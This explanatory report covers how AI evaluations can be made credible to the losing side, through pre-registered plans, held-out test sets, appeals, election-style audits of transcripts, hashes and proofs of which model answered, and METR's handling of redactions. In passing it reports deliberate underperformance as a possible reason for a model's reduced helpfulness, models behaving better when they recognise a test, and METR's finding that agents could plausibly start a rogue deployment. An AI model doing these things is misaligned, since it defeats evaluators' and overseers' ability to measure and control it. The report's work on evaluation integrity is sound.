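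**Elicitation.** Evaluators who tune their prompts and tools on the same questions they later score will exaggerate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. A 200-question benchmark could leave only 50 to score, and a result of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The Network accepts that evaluators can use a smaller share of a large benchmark for tuning. It also wants them to record every setting they tried and discarded.

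Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three levels of access, from questioning the model with little background information to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. An evaluator could register the minimum access and number of days it needs, and promise to call the evaluation incomplete if the company provides less. Otherwise a company could get a reassuring result by leaving the evaluator too little time to find problems.

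### Who holds the questions

A held-out test set is a set of test items that its curator keeps from developers and the public to prevent contamination. Everyone else must then trust the curator. A dishonest curator could leak questions to one developer or choose questions that suit that developer's models, and even an honest one could make mistakes in the answers that nobody outside would ever find. Expert reviewers missed many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so secret benchmarks probably contain faults too.

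Some curators also do business with the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) gives the example of Scale AI, which supplied data to leading developers while running a private ranking of models. Such a curator has a reason to write questions that favour its customers' models. It may also favour them unintentionally, because the experts who write a customer's training data may also judge the test answers, and they will tend to prefer models that learned from them.

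Bansal and Maini simulated this second problem using two AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' replies to 805 new queries. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time, even though no test question had leaked. Human experts may favor their own style less than AI models do, so we can't tell from this experiment how biased real rankings are.

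Bansal and Maini propose that curators publicly disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests. A registered plan could go further and bar the curator from selling training data to any company whose models it tests.

Even an independent curator can lose control of the questions when it tests a closed model, because it normally has to send them to the developer's computers. The plan should state whether the developer may record them. If nobody can verify that the developer didn't record them, the curator should assume the developer has the questions after the first test.

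| Policy | Protection against contamination | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret: the curator reuses the same items and never publishes them | Good at first, but weaker with each use | Very little | Everyone must trust the curator for years |
| Rotating: the curator writes new items for each round | Good, because old items no longer count | Whether a model's score changes suspiciously between rounds | New items are expensive and may be easier or harder than the old ones |
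| Published after use: the curator releases the items once the round is over | Good for one round only | The questions, the answers and the scoring | Every round needs new items, and some are too dangerous to publish |

Publishing the questions after use makes a result easiest for the losing side to challenge, because a company can point to any question it thinks was unfair. For ordinary abilities, this is usually the best policy if the evaluator can afford it. Publication also works well with rotation. The evaluator can publish most of the old questions and secretly reuse a few in the next round to check that the new ones are equally hard.

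Questions about weapons have to stay secret, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold them. Dividing the questions between two curators with different sources of income would add some protection, because if a model did much better on one curator's questions, investigators would have a reason to look for a leak.

### Whether fair rules persuade the losers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people take bad news better when they think the procedure was fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged disputes in the laboratory and varied how the hearing worked. Whether they won or lost, participants tended to prefer hearings where each side presented its own case over ones where the judge controlled the evidence. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to control how their case is presented because they expect this to produce a fairer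 result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also value a hearing as a sign of respect. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment by giving students a target for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

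Thinking a procedure is fair is different from accepting the decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and the researchers varied how each class decided whether to donate it or spend it on a celebration. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

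The table gives effects on acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in procedure | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all 27 experiments | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Citizens decide by referendum instead of experts deciding | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| People can discuss the proposal before experts decide | 0.015 (could be chance) | 0.18 |
| The organisers respect the first vote instead of forcing a second | 0.14 | 0.25 |

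On a seven-point scale, getting the outcome they wanted raised participants' acceptance by about two points on average, while a better procedure raised it by about a quarter of a point. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong as the procedure effect, which understates the gap in these averages. The outcome had a significant effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, but the procedure did in only seven. Getting the preferred outcome also made people rate the procedure as fairer in 25 of the 27.

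Letting people discuss the proposal before experts decided raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but hardly changed acceptance. This is the closest parallel to consulting a company before a test. Forcing a second vote in favour of the option that had lost the first produced one of the largest procedural effects, and is the closest parallel to changing the rules after a result. Evaluators may therefore gain more by sticking to their rules than by adding consultations.

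A company that fails a safety test is therefore unlikely to accept the result just because the procedure was fair. It has lawyers and shareholders, and may have billions of dollars at stake, while the students stood to lose a party. Nobody has run these experiments on companies, but evaluators should expect complaints even after an excellent procedure.

Fair rules may improve the evaluator's reputation more than they improve acceptance of any one result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), reviewing earlier research, report that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A company that resents one finding might still let the same evaluator test its next model. Regulators and journalists usually lose nothing from a bad result, and they can compare the company's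 complaint with the registered plan. If the company approved a threshold in March and calls it absurd in June, after failing, regulators and journalists have good reason to discount the complaint.

### Comments and appeals

Companies need a chance to correct factual errors and point out details that would be dangerous to publish before a report comes out. The plan can limit comments to those two purposes, set a deadline and require the evaluator to publish each request and the reply to it, leaving out only those details. People who wanted the opposite result, such as safety campaigners after a "safe" verdict, could have the same right to comment once the report is public.

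A right to comment may not convince the losing side that anyone listened. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that people responded well when politicians listened and explained themselves, but that people who lost a decision found it hard to believe politicians had done so. If the evaluator publishes a log of the comments, everyone else can at least see which ones it accepted.

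Steps taken after the decision can help too. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) reports two experiments about a fictional decision to close a school. Among 3,704 Swedes who imagined that their own child went there, acceptance and trust were higher if officials told parents directly, explained the benefits and let them influence how the closure happened. This worked whether or not officials had consulted parents beforehand. An evaluator could similarly tell the company first, explain its reasoning and invite proposals for fixing the problem, without reopening the finding. The researchers acknowledge that reactions to a short scenario may be a poor guide to real disputes.

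Unrestricted appeals would make it easier for a dangerous model to pass by luck. Suppose such a model has a 10% chance of passing each time it takes a test. If the developer can demand a retest after each failure and only the latest result counts, the chance of passing rises to 19% with one retest and 34% with up to three. A safer rule would allow an appeal only on specific grounds, such as a wrong answer key, a software fault or a departure from the plan. If the appeal succeeds, the evaluator would rerun the affected part with unused questions and publish both results.

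The people who decide appeals should not work for the evaluator or the developer, and the evaluator should name them before the test. Critics of a "safe" verdict need the same right of appeal as the developer, or the errors corrected will mostly be those that hurt the developer. The plan must also specify whether the developer can release the model while an appeal is pending. If it can, it could appeal just to gain time.

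### A plan for a test of dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether a new model can solve laboratory problems that specialists consider a barrier to making biological weapons. Specialists write 700 questions, and a government institute holds them. The evaluator will use 100 to tune its prompts and 300 to score the model, and will keep 300 in reserve. Before the plan is final, other specialists answer the questions and get 50% right on average, so the evaluator sets the threshold at 50%.

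The evaluator scores only one answer from the model to each question, because a novice would struggle to tell which of several answers was right. The evaluator compares the threshold with the 95% confidence interval, the range of true scores reasonably consistent with the result.

| Score on 300 questions | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under the plan | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 36–48% | Below the threshold | The company may release the model with its usual safeguards |
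| 45% | 39–51% | Unresolved | A second team uses the 300 reserve questions |
| 57% | 51–63% | Above the threshold | The company adds stronger safeguards before release |

If the model also scores 45% on the reserve questions, the interval for all 600 is 41–49%, which is below the threshold. A careful plan would use slightly wider intervals to account for checking the results twice. The company must treat the model as above the threshold if the combined result is still inconclusive, or if the evaluator finds signs that the model deliberately underperformed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests deliberate underperformance as one possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5.

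| Stage | What the evaluator publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The general question, threshold, consequences, number of questions, scoring rule, days and budget for elicitation, conflicts of interest, rules for comments and appeals, and a few harmless sample questions | The real questions and answers, and the list of topics |
| During | The start date, model version, access received, number of runs started, and any change to the plan with the reason for it | All scores |
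| After | The score and its interval, the verdict, every run, the log of changes, and comments with replies | The questions, the model's answers and its scores by topic |

The evaluator puts the withheld part of the plan in a file and publishes the file's digital fingerprint, so that anyone later allowed to see the file can check that nobody has changed it. The list of topics stays secret partly because the developer could otherwise train the model to fail on exactly those topics. Scores by topic stay secret because they would show attackers where the model is most useful. An evaluator that discovers a danger the plan didn't foresee should report it, but label it as outside the registered test.

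A high score on written questions doesn't prove that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. To test that, evaluators need people to do laboratory work, but they can use harmless stand-in tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that a suitable task must involve no hazardous materials and must not produce any if a beginner makes a likely mistake. It also recommends dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

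An evaluator could publish much more about a harmless stand-in than about a dangerous task, but the losing side could then argue that success at the stand-in is weak evidence of success at the dangerous task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, acknowledges that it is hard to judge how good a stand-in is. It suggests sending the study plan to an ethics review board and consulting a panel of expert advisers. If the evaluator names the panel and publishes its opinion of the stand-in before the test, nobody can claim that the experts changed their minds to suit the result.

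## Letting the losing side check the scoring

A registered plan fixes the scoring rule, but outsiders who have never seen the answers still have to trust that the evaluator applied it correctly. Voters face the same problem when machines count their ballots. In 2012 Philip Stark and David Wagner proposed evidence-based elections as a remedy. Appel and Stark (2020) explain in *Evidence-Based Elections* that officials should find the true winner and also give the public convincing evidence that they did. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) adds that the outcome should convince the losers in particular and leave them no valid grounds for a challenge.

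Appel and Stark argue that a voting system should be contestable and defensible. It is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the winner, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the reported winner is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, even if some software went wrong. Few AI evaluations meet either requirement. An honest evaluator accused of careless scoring can usually offer only its own assurance that it was careful.

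### How a risk-limiting audit works

Older election audits hand-counted a fixed percentage of votes or precincts and looked for errors. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, points out that people who check enough hand-marked ballots will nearly always find one that a machine misread. The errors matter only if they changed the winner.

A risk-limiting audit answers that question with a guarantee. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a known minimum chance of correcting the result. With a "risk limit" of 5%, that chance is at least 95%. The audit has six steps:

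1. Officials check that the paper ballots are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. For example, they compare the number of ballots sent to polling places with the number that voters cast, spoiled or left unused.
2. They list every box of ballots and how many it contains, without relying on the voting machines for the numbers.
3. They publish the machine tallies, so that nobody can adjust them later.
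4. They roll dice in public to start a random number generator, which picks the ballots to examine. The method is public, so anyone can repeat the draw.
5. People read the chosen ballots by hand until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot.
6. If a full count produces a different winner, it replaces the reported result.

Suppose a town reports 6,000 votes for the mayor and 4,000 for a challenger. To check the result, officials draw ballots at random. They start with the number 1 and multiply it by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot for the mayor and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for the challenger. Each factor is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the reported shares are right, divided by the probability of drawing it in a tie. The officials can stop when the number reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, because if the mayor had not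 won, the number would have at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high.

After 30 ballots, 18 of them for the mayor, the number is 1.8. It rises to 6.1 when the mayor has 54 of 90 ballots, and to 20.5 when the mayor has 90 of 150, at which point the officials stop. If the 150 ballots had split evenly, the number would have been about 0.05, and the officials would have had to continue, probably to a full count.

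A faster method compares each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. At a 5% risk limit, the sample size is about 7 divided by the winning margin, or 35 ballots in this town, if the officials find no errors. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the last candidate to qualify for the final round was ahead by 8.76% of the 7 million ballots. Appel and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed the result by comparing about 80 ballots, or by examining about 443 without the machine records. Each ballot takes about two minutes to find and read.

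All of this depends on trustworthy paper records. Some voting machines print the ballot for the voter, who is supposed to check it. In an experiment cited by Appel and Stark, researchers had such machines change one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. Officials could audit those ballots perfectly and still confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark call an audit of unreliable records "security theater".

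### Whether audits persuade the losers

The evidence that audits raise trust is much weaker than the mathematics behind the audits. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports a survey experiment in which some people saw a graphic about a real audit in one jurisdiction and others saw one about recycling. Every version of the audit graphic increased the share of people who were confident in that jurisdiction's elections, but none increased confidence in elections elsewhere. An evaluator that submits to an audit may therefore improve its own reputation without helping other evaluators.

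*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* reports survey experiments that Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran on 2,000 Americans. They found that people care much more about how officials conduct an audit, including who does the work, than about what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. Evaluators may therefore lose little by admitting small scoring mistakes.

These audits cost little because they check few ballots, but such small samples can also make them unconvincing. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), 105 people living in the United States felt less confident when they learned how few ballots officials would check. Checking 80 ballots out of 7 million can sound absurd to people who haven't seen the calculation. An AI company's engineers can follow the calculation, but an evaluator who also wants to convince the public might do well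 to check more transcripts than the mathematics requires.

Some surveys suggest that audits run by one party can lower confidence, particularly among people whose candidate won. This is a reason not to leave all the checking to the losing side.

Results from survey experiments may not carry over to real campaigns, where voters can ignore messages that survey participants have to look at. In survey experiments, a single 30-second video from election officials raised trust by about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a campaign in Texas during the 2024 election that did not raise conservative voters' general confidence in elections or change their beliefs about how often non-citizens vote.

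There is less evidence on observers and recounts. A researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don’t concede?* thought people found it persuasive that either side could speak up if it saw fraud. But the researcher was discussing this together with another fact, so the remark is weak evidence about the effect of observers alone. Recounts are hard to study because they usually follow very close races, in which both sides are already suspicious.

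How results are presented may matter too. Case, Atkeson and colleagues observe in *Election Transparency* that when election offices do use audit results, they tend to publish either dense data or very little information. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake by releasing thousands of log files with no summary.

The best reason to let the losing side check a result is that the check can find errors and produce evidence. It may also persuade some losers to accept the result, but it can't be relied on to do so.

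### Re-scoring a sample of transcripts

The method for auditing elections can be applied fairly well to AI evaluations, with transcripts as the paper trail. Transcripts are the full records of what the evaluator asked, what the model answered and what it did with any tools.

The evaluator numbers every transcript, including failed and abandoned runs, then publishes a code for the whole set that will no longer match if anyone changes a transcript or a score. The developer keeps its own log of requests, so it can confirm that no run is missing, much as election officials account for every ballot. The evaluator can also publish the individual scores without the questions, so that anyone can check the total. This check would catch some copying errors, like the one OpenAI's researchers found in their study of simulated deployment.

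Next, the evaluator, the company and a critic roll dice in public to choose which transcripts to check. Experts then re-score those transcripts under the registered rule, without seeing the original scores. The losing side should choose some but not all of the experts, since it has a motive to find errors. A panel named in the plan settles disagreements.

Transcripts are harder to judge than ballots. According to Appel and Stark, only about one ballot in 10,000 in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election was too unclear for officials to interpret. Experts will disagree much more often about whether an AI agent's plan for breaking into a network would have worked. The plan for checking scores should therefore count a score as an error only if the panel overturns it.

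If a share *e* of all scores is wrong, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain no errors is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 random transcripts would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. So experts who find none can rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, they need 299 transcripts with no errors. If they find an error or two, they need a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

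| Errors found in the sample | Transcripts needed to rule out an error rate of 5% or more | Transcripts needed to rule out an error rate of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The plan has to fix the sample size and the number of errors it allows. If the experts could check 59 transcripts and, after finding one error, extend the sample to 93, an evaluation with a 5% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Election auditors avoid this problem with methods, like the one used in the mayor's race, that let them stop or continue after every ballot.

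Ruling out a 5% error rate isn't enough if a lower rate could have changed the verdict. In the earlier example of a biology test with 300 questions, a model that answered 126 correctly (42%) was below the danger threshold. Eight more correct answers, for a total of 134, would have left the result unresolved. A campaigner who doubts the "below" verdict therefore wants to know whether the evaluator wrongly failed at least eight of the other 174 answers. If experts re-score a random 54 of those 174 and find none wrongly failed, they can rule out eight or more such mistakes at 95% confidence.

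A model that scored 57% had 171 correct answers and was above the threshold. Its developer would want to know whether at least five of those answers should have been marked wrong, because that would make the result unresolved. Ruling this out takes checking 77 of the 171 and finding no errors. With a test this small and a result this close, the experts might as well re-score everything. Sampling saves the most work when an evaluation has thousands of transcripts or a clear verdict.

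### What re-scoring can't catch

Even perfect scoring can't correct for a faulty test. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes, and an expert who had to apply those tests would have rejected the same fixes again. The re-scorers should therefore be able to report faulty questions separately, without changing the score under the registered rule. Re-scoring would also miss contamination, because a memorised answer is still correct, and it wouldn't reveal that the evaluator had barely tried to draw out the model's abilities.

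The developer could also have given the evaluator a different model from the one it released. An evaluator of a closed model can't confirm which model produced the answers it receives. The experts could audit every transcript honestly and still reach a conclusion about the wrong model, which resembles the problem with machine-printed ballots. Users noticed the switch in Meta's arena entry because they could download the released model.

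### Proving that nothing changed

An evaluator commits to its transcripts by publishing a code called a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The evaluator should add random text to each transcript before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short answer and check the guess against the code.

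The evaluator can also reveal a few transcripts without revealing the rest. It hashes each transcript, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a transcript belonged to the original set, it releases that transcript and the other hashes needed to recalculate the published one. For 1,000 transcripts, that takes only about ten hashes.

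Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, so an evaluator has little excuse for not doing it. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the evaluator published the hash. A transcript that was false to begin with will still match.

### Proving which model answered

Attested hardware can provide evidence of which model produced an answer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads a model and the software that runs it, the chip computes a hash of both and signs the hash with the key. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model the company said it would provide. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May, this can show that the expected model is running in a protected environment and that nobody has tampered with the code.

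Researchers are also using such hardware to let an evaluator test a model without the developer having to share the model or the evaluator having to share its questions. That would help keep a held-out test set secret.

Attestation is available now, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead, because the manufacturer controls the keys. According to the workshop summary, it also gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. The physical weakness is serious here because the developer, whom the evaluator needs to check, normally controls the building where the chips are kept.

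A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the chip. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular reply, and the proof keeps secret the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). Such proofs used to be far too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), citing research from 2024, described them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

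Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each reply, and anyone with the fingerprint can check the proof without seeing the weights. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator currently has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves to customers.

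Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving replies | About 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, which takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model |
| Storing a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
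| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works on 24 requests at once.

At these speeds, an evaluator could feasibly produce proofs for a short written test. If each of 300 questions and its answer came to 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove them all in about 47 minutes, and checking the proofs would take about an hour and a half. But Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve can't handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens. That is roughly 750 English words, including the question. The transcripts of AI agents, which matter most for many safety evaluations, are often far longer.

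In August 2026, a newer company, Attestable, reported proofs for a 16,000-token sequence on a smaller model. But as of 12 August, it had published nothing that would let others repeat its measurements or examine its method, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

The losing side would also have to trust FlashProve itself. Anthropic wrote proofs of FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and released the code for anyone to inspect. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program that people run all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

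Other methods take less computing but give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes a compact hash of the numbers a model calculates as it runs, which can expose a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker has to be able to run the same model, so for a closed model this would help only someone the developer trusts with the weights. A checker can also run the question again and compare the answers, but a model can give different answers even when nobody has tampered with it. The workshop summary mentions a prototype that overcomes this. Full cryptographic proofs take a lot of computing, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes work on proofs that take less.

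Proofs made during a test would not show what customers receive, so the company would also have to prove some of the replies it sends them. Proving every reply with FlashProve would currently be too expensive, but proving a random one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 10% to the chip time. The company would have to commit to its replies before anyone drew the sample, and find a way to protect customers' privacy.

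Even then, a matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen questions or answers, and a company could weaken those without changing the weights. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also pass this check, because its weights would be the same both times.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Many published scores lack even the simplest of these checks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

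- how people reviewed the benchmark, what they found and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests impose but the tasks don't mention
- what the benchmark's owners did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as its replacement. Five months later, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, with five engineers reviewing each suspicious task. It found that about 30% of the tasks in that part were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check which tasks it rejected or recalculate old scores without those tasks.

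The norm would also apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, without disclosing what was in the test or how it had checked the tasks. A company that can't publish its questions could still publish the number of tasks, the results of an outside review and a hash of the whole set.

Ganhotra's audit trail would show a lot about a benchmark's quality, but not whether someone scored a particular model correctly. A safety evaluation that could delay a release should have both the audit trail and a re-scored sample. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits of AI companies to be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible. They also propose a nonprofit body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could also run the dice rolls and keep the committed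 files.

If an expert needs 20 minutes to re-score a transcript, 59 transcripts take about 20 hours and 299 take about 100. A large company or a government institute can easily afford that, but a university group that runs a benchmark in its spare time may not be able to. Transcripts of agents that worked for hours would take much longer. Evaluators could apply stricter checks to results with serious consequences, and a challenger could pay a deposit that it gets back if the panel finds enough errors. Hashes and a list of scores take little enough work that every evaluator can provide them.

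Every expert who re-scores a transcript sees the question, and an expert chosen by a developer may remember and leak it. The evaluator should therefore retire those questions after the audit. A secret benchmark of 1,000 questions would lose nearly 300 of them after five audits of 59 transcripts each, so evaluators would have to keep writing new ones. They should also limit each result to one audit, or a developer could keep demanding audits to collect the questions. Evaluators that already publish their questions after use don't need these precautions.

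Transcripts can also reveal a developer's secrets. If a rival's staff re-scored a few hundred of a leading model's answers, including its private reasoning, they might learn something about how to build a competing model. In a dispute over rankings, the rival should therefore nominate independent experts instead of its own staff.

A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous should not go to everyone who disputes the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The losing side could nominate specialists who already have permission to handle such material. They would re-score the sample in a secure room and publish only the number of scoring errors they found.

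An AI company that loses can probably find such specialists among its own biosecurity staff. A campaign group that disputes a "safe" verdict may not know any, so a government institute or an independent panel would have to keep a list of qualified people for it to choose from. The group's members would still have to trust the specialists' account of the transcripts, but they could at least choose the specialists.

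## Publishing a result when part of the evidence is secret

Specialists who re-score dangerous transcripts in a secure room can at least publish how many errors they found. Other conclusions depend on evidence that is much harder to summarise. For example, METR used internal forecasts, training records and conversations with staff to find out whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers will never see most of that evidence.

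Companies and evaluators withhold evidence that could help someone build a weapon, copy a product or break into a computer system. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Readers then have to trust that the company showed the evaluator everything relevant, that the evaluator understood it, and that nothing withheld would have changed their own minds.

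A version of the earlier calculation about suspicion shows how much less persuasive evidence becomes when it is secret. Suppose an evaluator would certainly find a piece of evidence if a company's research speed had doubled, and would have a 2% chance of finding it otherwise. A reader who can examine the evidence should multiply their odds that the speed doubled by 50. A reader who can't, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluator would claim to have the evidence regardless, should multiply them by only about 8.5. Weak evidence loses much less. If seeing the evidence would only have doubled a reader's odds, the sceptical reader should still multiply theirs by 1.8.

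Secrecy most weakens the strongest evidence, which is often what companies most want to protect. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier models, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. It called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's admission that this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The hidden evidence supported the more reassuring explanation, so a sceptic had good reason to want to see it.

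### Who decides what to publish

A company has the most control if it can veto publication. METR acknowledges that it used to need companies' approval to publish some evaluation reports. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before it came out. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. Sato wrote that they did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report METR did not intend as formal oversight. But if a company vetoes an entire report, outsiders may never know it existed.

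The four companies in METR's pilot of February and March 2026 could not veto the public report. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report* and sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication. The report's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it.

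The companies could also leave the pilot without a public announcement until they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. They could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits setting a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author might do that, but METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced such decisions.

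Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment of the company that METR published on 5 November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

| Work | What the company controlled | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text before publication | The kinds of material removed, and that the conclusions did not change |
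| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Each company could redact its own information or leave silently, but could not veto the report | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had used this right, and that important evidence was missing |

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers learn something from the absence of a warning. Suppose companies remove something important from 30 of every 100 reports. If evaluators can't mention redactions, any report has a 30% chance of lacking something important. If they warn readers in 20 of the 30 cases and misjudge or overlook the rest, 10 of the 80 reports without a warning (about 13%) still lack something important. If they warn readers in all 30 cases, none of the reports without a warning do.

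The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter goes further and asks that evaluators have full editorial control. A company that accepted this could still keep a secret by never showing it to the evaluator. Anthropic has not given full editorial control to the METR team it began embedding in October and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

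### Four questions about a redaction

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or otherwise act in ways that lead to a catastrophe. METR had the full version, while the public had one with five passages missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* asks four questions about them:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
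- **Justification:** does the evaluator agree with the company's public reasons?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do the missing passages bear on any substantive disagreement between the evaluator and the company?

METR had already used the same questions in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

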